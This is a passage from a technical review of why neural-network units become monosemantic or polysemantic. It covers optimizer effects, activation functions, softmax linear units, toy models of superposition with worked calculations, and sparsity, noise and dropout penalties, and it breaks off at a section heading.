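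Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause in a small model. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) adds support by showing that a modified Adam, which calculates its averages in a rotated basis, nearly eliminated the extreme values.

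*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also reports fewer extreme values with smaller learning rates and with a larger $\varepsilon$, which makes Adam's step sizes more equal. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), higher learning rates raised the ratio of the largest to the median value for every optimiser tested. The ratio was lowest for Muon, whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes in the way Adam's do. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon also avoided extreme dimensions, but its designers had changed the architecture too, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that the effects of the optimiser and the architecture need to be separated.

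The same dependence on axes appears inside attention layers. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but had attention weights rotated relative to each other. Each pair remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the weight products that determine attention differed by 56%.

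Adam may benefit from the standard axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a network less well when a random rotation mixes all of the network's weights. Elhage and colleagues found that their rotated models performed as well as unrotated ones. The two results need not contradict each other, because Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream and did not mix weights from different layers.

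None of this shows that the special dimensions are dedicated to concepts. *From Attention to Activation* models the activations as one extreme value plus an "informative" remainder that follows a bell curve, which would put most of the content in the other dimensions. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that some learned features align with the extreme dimensions. Kurtosis can't show whether a dimension is dedicated to a concept, because a dimension that is large for every word would raise it just as much as one that responds to a single concept.

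### How the shape of the function matters

ReLU, tanh and the bell curve all privilege single units, but they lead those units to respond to different things. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Istvan Berkeley and colleagues examined networks of "value units", which respond most when their weighted sum $z$ is close to a preferred value $\mu$:

$$a = e^{-\pi(z-\mu)^2}$$

The unit's activation is 1 when its summed input equals the preferred value, 0.46 when the sum is 0.5 away and 0.04 when it is 1 away. Plots of a unit's activations for all the inputs often showed separate bands, and the inputs in a band tended to share recognisable properties. The bands make the unit easier to interpret, but a unit with several informative bands is not dedicated to one concept. Because the curve is symmetrical, sums above and below the preferred value can land in the same band.

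ReLU and tanh differ in how they treat inputs that already activate a unit strongly. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes, two clusters per class. For a unit with fixed outgoing weights, the change in its incoming weights is proportional to

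$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ combines the network's error on input $x_i$ with the outgoing weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function.

If a unit's sum is 2 for one cluster and −0.2 for another in the same class, the ReLU slopes are 1 and 0, so only the first cluster affects the unit's weights and the unit becomes more specialised in it. With tanh, the slopes are 0.07 and 0.96, so the second cluster has more influence and the unit's responses to the two clusters become more alike.

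The trained networks behaved accordingly. All the tanh units came to distinguish the two classes, while many ReLU units also distinguished clusters within a class. When the network had to give two yes-or-no labels to the four clusters, about half of the ReLU units responded mainly to one cluster. Alleman and colleagues found the same general contrast in deeper networks and in image classifiers, although its size varied.

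Capping ReLU at 1, so that it was flat at both ends like tanh, made the networks behave almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU sideways to make it straight around zero had only a modest effect. The difference between tanh and ReLU networks also depended on the task. With noisy training inputs, tanh networks became more like ReLU networks. When the clusters of each class sat at opposite corners of a square, so that no straight line could separate the classes, neither function produced units that simply followed the labels.

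ReLU tends to produce units that respond to particular kinds of input, while tanh tends to produce units that distinguish the output classes. Neither is more localist in general. If all the tanh units distinguish the same two classes, each is informative about the output, but they mostly duplicate one another. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* describes a related effect, in which units come to respond to one small region of their input without any explicit penalty on activity. This happens because of how nonlinear units learn from non-Gaussian inputs.

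Activation functions with the same general shape can produce different codes. In *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham (2023) trained model circuits of sigmoid units to sort stimuli into two categories. They measured a unit's selectivity by comparing how much its responses differ between categories with how much they differ within them. Average selectivity rose in every circuit that learned the task.

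In some circuits, about half of the units preferred each category. In others, units that responded strongly to one category also responded strongly to the other, and most units preferred the same category. The pattern depended on the sigmoid's threshold and steepness, the learning rates and the number of stimuli. A rise in selectivity is weak evidence for dedicated units, because a unit can distinguish two categories reliably while responding strongly to both.

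### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function specifically to discourage polysemantic units in transformers. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each unit's sum by that unit's share of an exponential total over the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Units thus compete with one another. If four units have sums of (4, 0, 0, 0), the first has an activation of about 3.8. If the same overall strength is spread out as (2, 2, 2, 2), each unit has an activation of only 0.5. A concept therefore loses little of its strength when it has its own unit, but three quarters of it when spread over four units.

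By itself, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU restored the lost performance. Evaluators compared these models with ordinary transformers by reading text that strongly activated a unit, without knowing which model the unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses.

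In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% in ordinary models to 60% in SoLU models. In the largest, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five units out of the 60 taken from each model, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the LayerNorm may account for part of the gain.

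LayerNorm also weakens the case that SoLU removed polysemanticity. It divides a layer's activations by their overall spread, so if SoLU has shrunk all of them, LayerNorm enlarges them again. A concept spread over many units can therefore pass through SoLU as small activations and regain its strength afterwards. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it, although this check was informal and not blinded.

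Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure because it leaves out weaker responses, as do the top images for AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit. SoLU probably did move some concepts onto single units. But performance recovered fully only once LayerNorm let through concepts that were spread across several units, which suggests that the models still needed such concepts.

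## Representing more concepts than there are units

Feature superposition could explain why SoLU models still seemed to need concepts spread over several units. A language model has to represent far more concepts than a layer has units, and it could store them as overlapping directions. Researchers call these concepts features and treat each one as a number that is zero when the concept is absent. Feature superposition differs from the superposition catastrophe, in which several active patterns blend ambiguously, although such blending also limits how many features can share a layer.

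### A model small enough to solve by hand

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network for which they knew every feature in advance. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into a smaller number $m$ of hidden units and then tries to restore them:

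$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^Th + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and output $i$ reads the hidden layer along that same direction. The loss is the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts.

The smallest interesting case has two features, one hidden unit and no bias. Each feature is present with probability $p$, and the importances are 1 and $I$. With $W = [1, 0]$, the network keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2. The second output is then always zero, so its error is $x_2$. The average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so dropping feature 2 adds $Ip/3$ to the expected loss.

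With $W = [1, -1]$, the hidden activation is $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only feature 2 is present, with a value of 0.6, the hidden activation is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which are both correct. Errors occur only when both features are present, which has probability $p^2$. If their values are 0.8 and 0.6, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.6, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such numbers is 1/6, so sharing costs $p^2(1+I)/6$. It beats dropping feature 2 when

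$$\frac{p^2(1+I)}{6} < \frac{Ip}{3}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

For $I = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.18. At $p = 0.1$, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 0.0033 and sharing gives 0.0018, but at $p = 0.5$ the losses are 0.017 and 0.046. If feature 2 is more important than feature 1, it is better to drop feature 1, and sharing gives a lower loss than dropping it when $p < 2/(1+I)$. Sharing works better for rare features because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to $p$, while the loss from sharing is proportional to $p^2$.

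Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram of this case, showing which solution a network reaches at each combination of importance and sparsity. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten networks at each point. When features were common, the network used the hidden dimension only for the more important one. When features were rare, it stored both in opposite directions. The boundaries were sharp, as the calculation predicts, because the best solution switches where two loss curves cross.

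*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to a comment by Tom McGrath, who calculated the losses exactly and found another solution, in a "confused feature" region. If both features are common and important, the best weights are both near $1/\sqrt{2}$, so each output is half the sum of the two features. When the features are equally important, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than the loss for opposite directions once $p$ exceeds 4/7. The unit is then polysemantic even though the features are not sparse, and the network's outputs no longer distinguish them.

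Without the ReLU on the output, the benefit of representing extra features never outweighs the interference, so the network keeps only the $m$ most important features. The choice of readout also matters to anyone measuring what the layer represents. Shi and colleagues consider two features that are either 0 or 1 and share a dimension in opposite directions. If each is present 1% of the time, a ReLU readout explains about 99% of a feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

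Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, with value $t$, the outputs before the ReLU are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and the ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. In a network with 20 features and five hidden units, Elhage and colleagues found that the less important features were the first to share dimensions as sparsity increased, initially in opposite pairs. They suspected that the neatest shapes, such as pentagons and tetrahedra, were partly specific to their model.

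### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the hidden dimensions as a budget. The capacity of feature $i$ is the fraction of a dimension it gets:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each in the 120-degree arrangement has $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

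At the lowest loss, a little extra capacity must lower the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity to the feature that benefits more would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if it would still benefit more than the others from extra capacity once it has one, and it gets no capacity if it would benefit less than the others even from its first bit. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because if each extra bit of capacity lowered the loss more than the last, the best allocation would give each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

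Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network of squaring units that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent and average zero, and the network has fewer units than features. The result depends on $k$, the kurtosis of a feature's values across inputs:

| Importance of the feature | Capacity |
|---|---|
| $v_i > \lambda$ | A full dimension |
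| $2\lambda/(k-1) < v_i < \lambda$ | A fraction of a dimension |
| $v_i < 2\lambda/(k-1)$ | None |

The cutoff $\lambda$ takes whatever value uses up the budget. If the kurtosis $k$ is 3 or less, the middle band disappears and no features share. A feature that is present with probability $p$, and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 when present, has a kurtosis of $9/(5p)$, so such features can share only if they are present less than 60% of the time. At $p = 0.1$ the kurtosis is 18, and every feature whose importance is between 12% and 100% of the cutoff shares. The exact cutoffs are specific to this model, but the general pattern matches the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues.

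In more recent theoretical work on larger layers, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026, *Emergent phases of superposition*) trained the model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 of which were present at a time. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none, although nothing distinguished them before training. The group with clear directions always contained more features than the layer had hidden units. This group was larger in wider layers, and in wide enough layers it included every feature.

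This happens because leaving a feature out has a fixed cost, while the interference from including it shrinks as the layer widens. With $n$ features and an average of $E$ present, the width at which all of them fit grows roughly as

$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

For 50 and 10,000, this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor, compared with 10,000 if every feature had its own dimension. The number of features per dimension peaked near the transition. Widening a narrow layer therefore makes it more crowded at first, because the network uses the new dimensions to represent features it had left out. Beyond the transition, extra width reduces the overlap, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. If some features are more common than others, the network tends to represent the common ones first, and representing all the features takes a wider layer.

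*Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity. It proves that if a model uses all of its capacity, its features fall into separate groups, and each group covers its own part of the space evenly. Superposition may speed up learning. In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time in networks with superposition, whereas the rate depended on the data in networks without it.

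A network needs more units to compute with features than to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit on networks that compute many yes-or-no features at once. Storing $d$ such features can take only on the order of $\log d$ dimensions, but under certain assumptions about the network's depth and weights, a layer of $m$ units can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ of them. This limit still allows many more features than units.

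### From shared dimensions to shared units

In the original toy model, a feature with a capacity of 1 has its own direction but not necessarily its own unit, because the hidden layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis.

To study units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They used ten features and five units, trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each unit represented a single feature. As features became rarer, some units became polysemantic, representing two or more features, while others in the same network still represented one. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks shows which code has the lowest loss, but it is weaker evidence of what a single training run will find.

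Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this version. Copying an input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, so a network that can use hidden biases makes them all positive, which keeps the units in the range where ReLU changes nothing. They therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which a pair of ReLU units can compute as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. This task makes the hidden activation function useful, and the features line up with the units.

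### Polysemantic units by accident

Polysemantic units can result from a shortage of dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that such units can also arise by chance from the random initial weights, even when a layer has a unit for every feature.

Their model resembles the toy model but has at least as many hidden units as features and a penalty on hidden activity. A feature starts with small random weights to all the units. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount, so the largest weight grows and the others shrink to zero. The unit that responded most to a feature at the start usually comes to represent it.

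Two features collide if they start out with the same strongest unit. Whichever unit that is for the first feature, the chance that it is also the strongest for the second is $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \approx \frac{n^2}{2m}$$

In about half of the collisions, the two weights have the same sign, and interference between the features pushes one of them to another unit. In the other half, the signs are opposite, as in the worked example's $[1, -1]$, and the unit keeps both features. That leaves about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic units. With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and experiments over this range roughly agreed.

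Because each training input contained only one feature, giving two features opposite signs on the same unit never caused an error, and separating them would not have reduced the loss. If the features sometimes occurred together, sharing a unit would cause errors, and training might separate some of them. But the pressure to do so could be very weak, since two independent features that are each present in 1% of inputs occur together in only one input in 10,000. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that regularization or the randomness of training can outweigh so rare a signal, even if the lowest-loss solution keeps the features apart.

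Lecomte and colleagues present accidental sharing as an addition to the capacity account, and both causes could operate in one network. If units are polysemantic because there are too few dimensions, sharing should end once the layer has room for every useful feature, whereas accidental sharing should only halve each time the number of units doubles. With 256 features, accidental sharing would still be expected to produce one polysemantic unit in a layer of about 16,000 units.

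The accounts also differ on which features share a unit. Elhage and colleagues found that networks short of dimensions tend to combine features that rarely occur together, so separate training runs on the same data should produce similar groupings. If the sharing is accidental, the groupings should change with the random seed, because collisions depend on the initial weights. Separating the features should raise the loss if sharing saves dimensions, but leave it unchanged or lower it if the sharing is accidental.

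### Adding units and changing the training

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) mixed 512 features at random into 64 input numbers and trained a network with a layer of 1,024 ReLU units to recover them. On average, eight features were present at a time. They counted a unit as monosemantic if, when each feature was presented alone, one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the unit's total response.

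Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the other four had units that were almost monosemantic. At low rates, many units were polysemantic. Low loss therefore doesn't determine how a network represents features in its units, and a network may have polysemantic units simply because of the path its training took.

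The monosemantic units had negative biases, which keep a unit inactive until its input is strong enough, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1 and used a small weight decay to move them gradually towards zero. This produced mostly monosemantic codes at every learning rate, at about the same loss. When they changed the task to computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but negative starting biases alone no longer produced them reliably.

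These results favour an explanation based on the training path, but they don't match the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe. Most polysemantic units responded to most of the 512 features, rather than to two that happened to share a unit. Even the most monosemantic networks had about one such unit per input number (33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these units mainly compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its outputs.

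Their test for monosemantic units was also lenient because it presented features one at a time, whereas eight were usually present in training. Since 512 features share 64 inputs, several other features together can look like the one a unit represents. A unit that passes the test can therefore still activate on ordinary inputs that lack its feature.

When Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of units, wider layers had more monosemantic ones. The loss fell until there were as many units as features, then fell little further. The share of monosemantic units peaked at the same point, although longer training might have raised it in the widest layers. The negative starting bias made the loss slightly worse in layers of 256 to 512 units and slightly better in wider ones. This fits the capacity account, in which dedicated units are a good solution only if there are enough of them. But in layers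 of 128 units or fewer, the bias made no visible difference to the loss, which a simple version of that account doesn't predict.

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, rare features lead to polysemantic units because they can share a unit with little added error. In Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, common features made units polysemantic instead, and almost no monosemantic units remained once an average input contained about twice as many features as it had dimensions. The features in this experiment were compressed into fewer dimensions before they reached the units. When few features are present, the network can recover them and give each its own unit, but when many are present, the compressed input no longer contains enough information to separate them. The effect of feature sparsity on single units therefore depends on where in the network the shortage of dimensions occurs.

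Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added units to a network without adding weights. The task was to detect whether all four inputs were on in at least one of eight groups. They trained a network with eight units, split each unit into two that received different halves of the inputs, removed a few of the smallest weights to keep the total constant, and continued training. The original network, trained for just as long, was 78.7% accurate. The split network reached 99.4% when the split kept each group's inputs together and 88.7% when it divided the inputs at random.

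Random splitting can help because a collision requires all eight inputs of two groups to reach the same unit. If each unit receives half of the inputs, the chance of that is about $1/2^8$, and there are twice as many units, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. The gains were generally larger when there were more groups for each unit, as the capacity account predicts. But the split also made the connections sparser, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width. Jermyn and colleagues had tried random sparse connections, fixed from the start of training, to get many units with less computation, but the losses rose considerably.

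Widening a network doesn't always make its units more selective. It didn't in Martin's small classifiers, but those had only a handful of classes to distinguish, so even the narrow ones probably had enough units.

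## Penalties on activity, noise and dropout

A network with enough units for every concept may still mix several concepts in one unit. Designers can discourage this by penalizing activity, either with an extra term in the loss or with noise that makes every active unit a source of error. The effect depends on the form of the penalty and on how often each concept occurs.

### Sparse coding and the L1 penalty

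In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns while keeping its activity sparse. In the form that is now standard, the loss is

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $\phi_i$ is the pattern it adds to the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The learned patterns were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that activate neurons in the visual cortex.

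The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activations. An L2 penalty adds up their squares, so it depends only on the length of the activation vector, and rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. If a concept of strength 1 has its own unit, both penalties are 1. If two units share it equally, with activations of 0.71 each, the L2 penalty is still 1 but the L1 penalty rises to 1.41.

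With several concepts, the L1 penalty can favor mixed units over dedicated ones. Suppose two independent concepts are each present, at strength 1, with probability $p$. Two dedicated units have an expected L1 penalty of $2p$. If a 45-degree rotation mixes the concepts across the two units, the penalty is 1.41 whether one concept is present or both, so its expected value is $\sqrt{2}(2p - p^2)$. Dedicated units have the lower expected penalty only when $p$ is below about 0.59. At $p = 0.1$, the expected penalty is 0.20 for dedicated units and 0.27 for mixed units, but at $p = 0.9$ it is 1.80 and 1.40. For two variables that are always either −1 or 1, the penalty is always 2 with dedicated units and 1.41 with mixed units.

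In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) found that sparsity penalties of various strengths failed to separate six independent variables that were spread evenly over a range, but the same kind of penalty did separate six categories of which only one was present at a time. Researchers at the AI company Conjecture made artificial activations with known features in superposition and recovered those features using an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. An L1 penalty therefore helps most with rare concepts, which also share dimensions most easily.

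Networks can also reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by making activations smaller and the next layer's weights larger. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that an L1 penalty produced edge-like patterns only when they fixed the size of the weights. The penalty also left most units dead, meaning they never responded to any input. Dead units make a layer look sparse, but the remaining units may still respond to many things.

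### Non-negative activity and an energy cost

An L2 penalty can favour dedicated units if activations cannot be negative. Whittington and colleagues proved this for codes in which each unit is a weighted sum of independent variables plus a constant. They call the average sum of squared activations the code's energy.

Take two independent variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Dedicated units need a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, which gives activations of $1+s_1$ and $1+s_2$. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, each unit needs a constant of $\sqrt{2}$:

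| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Dedicated units | Sum of squares | Mixed units | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 2 | 8 | 2.83, 1.41 | 10 |
| 1 | −1 | 2, 0 | 4 | 1.41, 2.83 | 10 |
| −1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 4 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
| Average | | | 4 | | 6 |

Both codes carry the same information. The mixed code has a higher penalty because its units need a larger constant to stay non-negative when both variables lower their activity at once, and that constant raises their activity on every input. An L1 penalty on these shifted codes would also favour dedicated units, by 2 to 2.83, so the result comes from non-negativity rather than squaring.

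In general, let $M_{jk}$ be the weight of variable $k$ in unit $j$, and let every variable have variance $\sigma^2$ and range from $-a$ to $a$. If the activations have a total variance of $C$, the lowest possible energy is

$$\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|$$

The last term is zero only if no unit depends on more than one variable. In the example, the first term is 4 for both codes, and the last term adds 2 for the mixed code. The argument does not limit how many units can represent the same variable, since four units at half the activity have the same total energy as one unit at full activity. It also assumes that every combination of the variables' values occurs.

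Whittington and colleagues tested the idea on a linear network with 188 hidden units whose inputs were mixtures of six independent variables. Its units became selective for single variables only when the network combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights. Leaving out any one of the three produced units that responded to several variables.

They extended the proof to layers that must reconstruct mixed data, but a later correction restricts this theorem to linear codes. The counterexample represents a quantity $t$ with two units, $\text{ReLU}(t)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-t)$. One of the two is always zero, so neither needs a constant, and their squares add up to $t^2$. In the example above, pairs for $s_1$ and $s_2$ would have an energy of 2, and so would pairs for the rotated mixtures. Both sets of pairs have lower energy than the single dedicated units, and minimizing energy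 doesn't favor one set over the other. For nonlinear networks the evidence comes from experiments, in which deep ReLU networks with these penalties did develop selective units, sometimes only in their later layers.

### Noise in the input

Noise can make a layer sparse without any explicit penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. Suppose the noise changes a unit's sum by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the sum without noise is 3, almost all of the noise passes through the ReLU, and the activation's mean squared error is about 1. If the sum is 0, the ReLU blocks the negative half of the noise and the error is 0.5. If it is −3, the error is only 0.0002. A unit therefore passes on the least noise if its sum stays well below zero whenever its activation isn't needed for the reconstruction.

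A unit copes better with noise when its incoming weights closely match a distinctive feature, so that the feature raises its activation far above zero, and a negative bias keeps it inactive the rest of the time. Larger incoming weights do not help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. Units with similar incoming weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up, which favors networks whose units respond to different features.

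In a network with 10,000 hidden units, more noise led to fewer active units per image, and no units died before the sparse code had formed. The layer stayed sparse after Bricken and colleagues removed the noise. Sigmoid and tanh networks did not generally become sparse. The explanation predicts this result because these functions are flat at both ends, so a unit can block noise by being fully on as well as by being off.

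The effect also appeared in a small language model with three layers. When it was trained with strong noise, 6%, 2% and 13% of the MLP units in the three layers were active, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in an ordinary model, and performance did not fall significantly. In the image classifier AlexNet, however, accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from dead units.

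Other kinds of noise can have similar effects. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports sparse activity after training with wrong or softened labels. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) found that noise inside a network can make its units' activity sparser and less correlated, but can also spread information across the units.

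These results don't show that noise produces dedicated units. A unit in the language model that is active for 2% of words could still respond to dozens of unrelated words. Bricken and colleagues suggest only that noise might reduce polysemanticity. In the image networks, many units learned edges and spots, but *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* shows that localised responses can develop without pressure for sparsity.

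### Dropout and duplicate units

Dropout sets each unit's activation to zero at random during training, independently of the other units. If a concept depends on one unit and the dropout rate is 50%, the network loses the concept half the time. With five copies of the unit, it loses the concept only one time in 32. Copying a unit doesn't protect against noise in the input, because exact copies receive the same noise.

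Dropout might also favour copies of dedicated units over shared ones. In the distributed code for apes and vegetables, units 1 and 2 represent a chimpanzee, and units 1 and 3 a gorilla. If dropout silences unit 2, a chimpanzee activates only unit 1, which could also indicate a gorilla. If each animal had two units of its own, losing one would weaken the signal without making it ambiguous.

This advantage disappears in some settings. Suppose four linear units carry two concepts, one of which is present at strength 1, and dropout silences half of the units at random during training and doubles the rest. If each concept has two dedicated units, the network's estimate of the present concept has a variance of 1/2, while its estimate of the absent one is exactly zero. If all four units mix the concepts, with the same total activity and the same total squared outgoing weights, both estimates have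 a variance of 1/4. The total squared error is the same in both cases, so dropout would favour dedicated units only if the loss penalised a false signal for an absent concept more than an equally large error about a present one.

In a 2018 study of small networks, Gale and colleagues found more dedicated units at higher dropout rates. There is also indirect evidence that it matters whether the noise is independent across units. Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert (2019), in *Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks*, replaced dropout with noise that is correlated across units, and found sparser hidden layers whose units were less entangled. This fits the account, because copies of a unit offer less protection when noise hits them together, but counting duplicates would be a better test.

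### Training for or against selectivity

A more direct approach is to put selectivity itself into the loss. For *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers on

$$\text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity index}$$

so that a positive $\alpha$ rewards units that prefer one class and a negative $\alpha$ penalises them. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting.

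In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the average index was 0.35 without the extra term. Lowering it to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at an index of 0.12 and was worse below 0.10. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting the index by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, but cutting it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

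Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched each layer for the weighted combination with the highest possible selectivity index. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty removed some selectivity from the earlier layers altogether, but near the output the selectivity may have remained in combinations of units.

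Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25% at the strongest. They considered whether units had reached a high selectivity index by hardly ever responding. Such sparse responses can't explain the first part of the decline, because most units still responded to at least 80% of the images at a strength where selectivity had risen and accuracy had already dropped.

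The experiment shows that forcing units to specialise in output classes harms a network's performance. It provides less evidence about units for smaller features that several classes share, such as a wheel or a wing.

### The dispute over language models

Researchers have argued both that monosemantic units hurt language models' performance and that they help it. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer such units. When they silenced a unit that responded to French, the loss on French text rose less in larger models than in smaller ones. They then designed a training method to suppress monosemantic units and report that it worked well on language, image and physics tasks.

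Their evidence has two weaknesses. A larger model may be less affected by the loss of its French unit because it has spare copies, not because it represents French in a distributed way. Their measure, the squared distance of an activation from the unit's average divided by the unit's variance, is also high for any rare, strong response, including one that occurs for several unrelated concepts.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, found no consistent relation between model size and a proxy for monosemanticity. They argued for encouraging monosemanticity during preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To do this, they added a penalty on correlated activations, which they compared with ordinary preference tuning and an L1 penalty. On a toxicity dataset, GPT-3.5 judged that 44% of a Llama 2 model's answers met the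 criteria with ordinary tuning, 50% with the L1 penalty and 56% with the correlation penalty. Across three models and three datasets, the correlation penalty did better than the L1 penalty in eight of nine comparisons.

But uncorrelated units need not be monosemantic. For example, the mixed units $p+q$ and $p-q$ are uncorrelated if $p$ and $q$ are independent and have equal variance. The two sides of the dispute manipulated different quantities, rare responses and correlations, so their results can both be right without settling whether dedicated units help.

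### Models with a fixed number of active units

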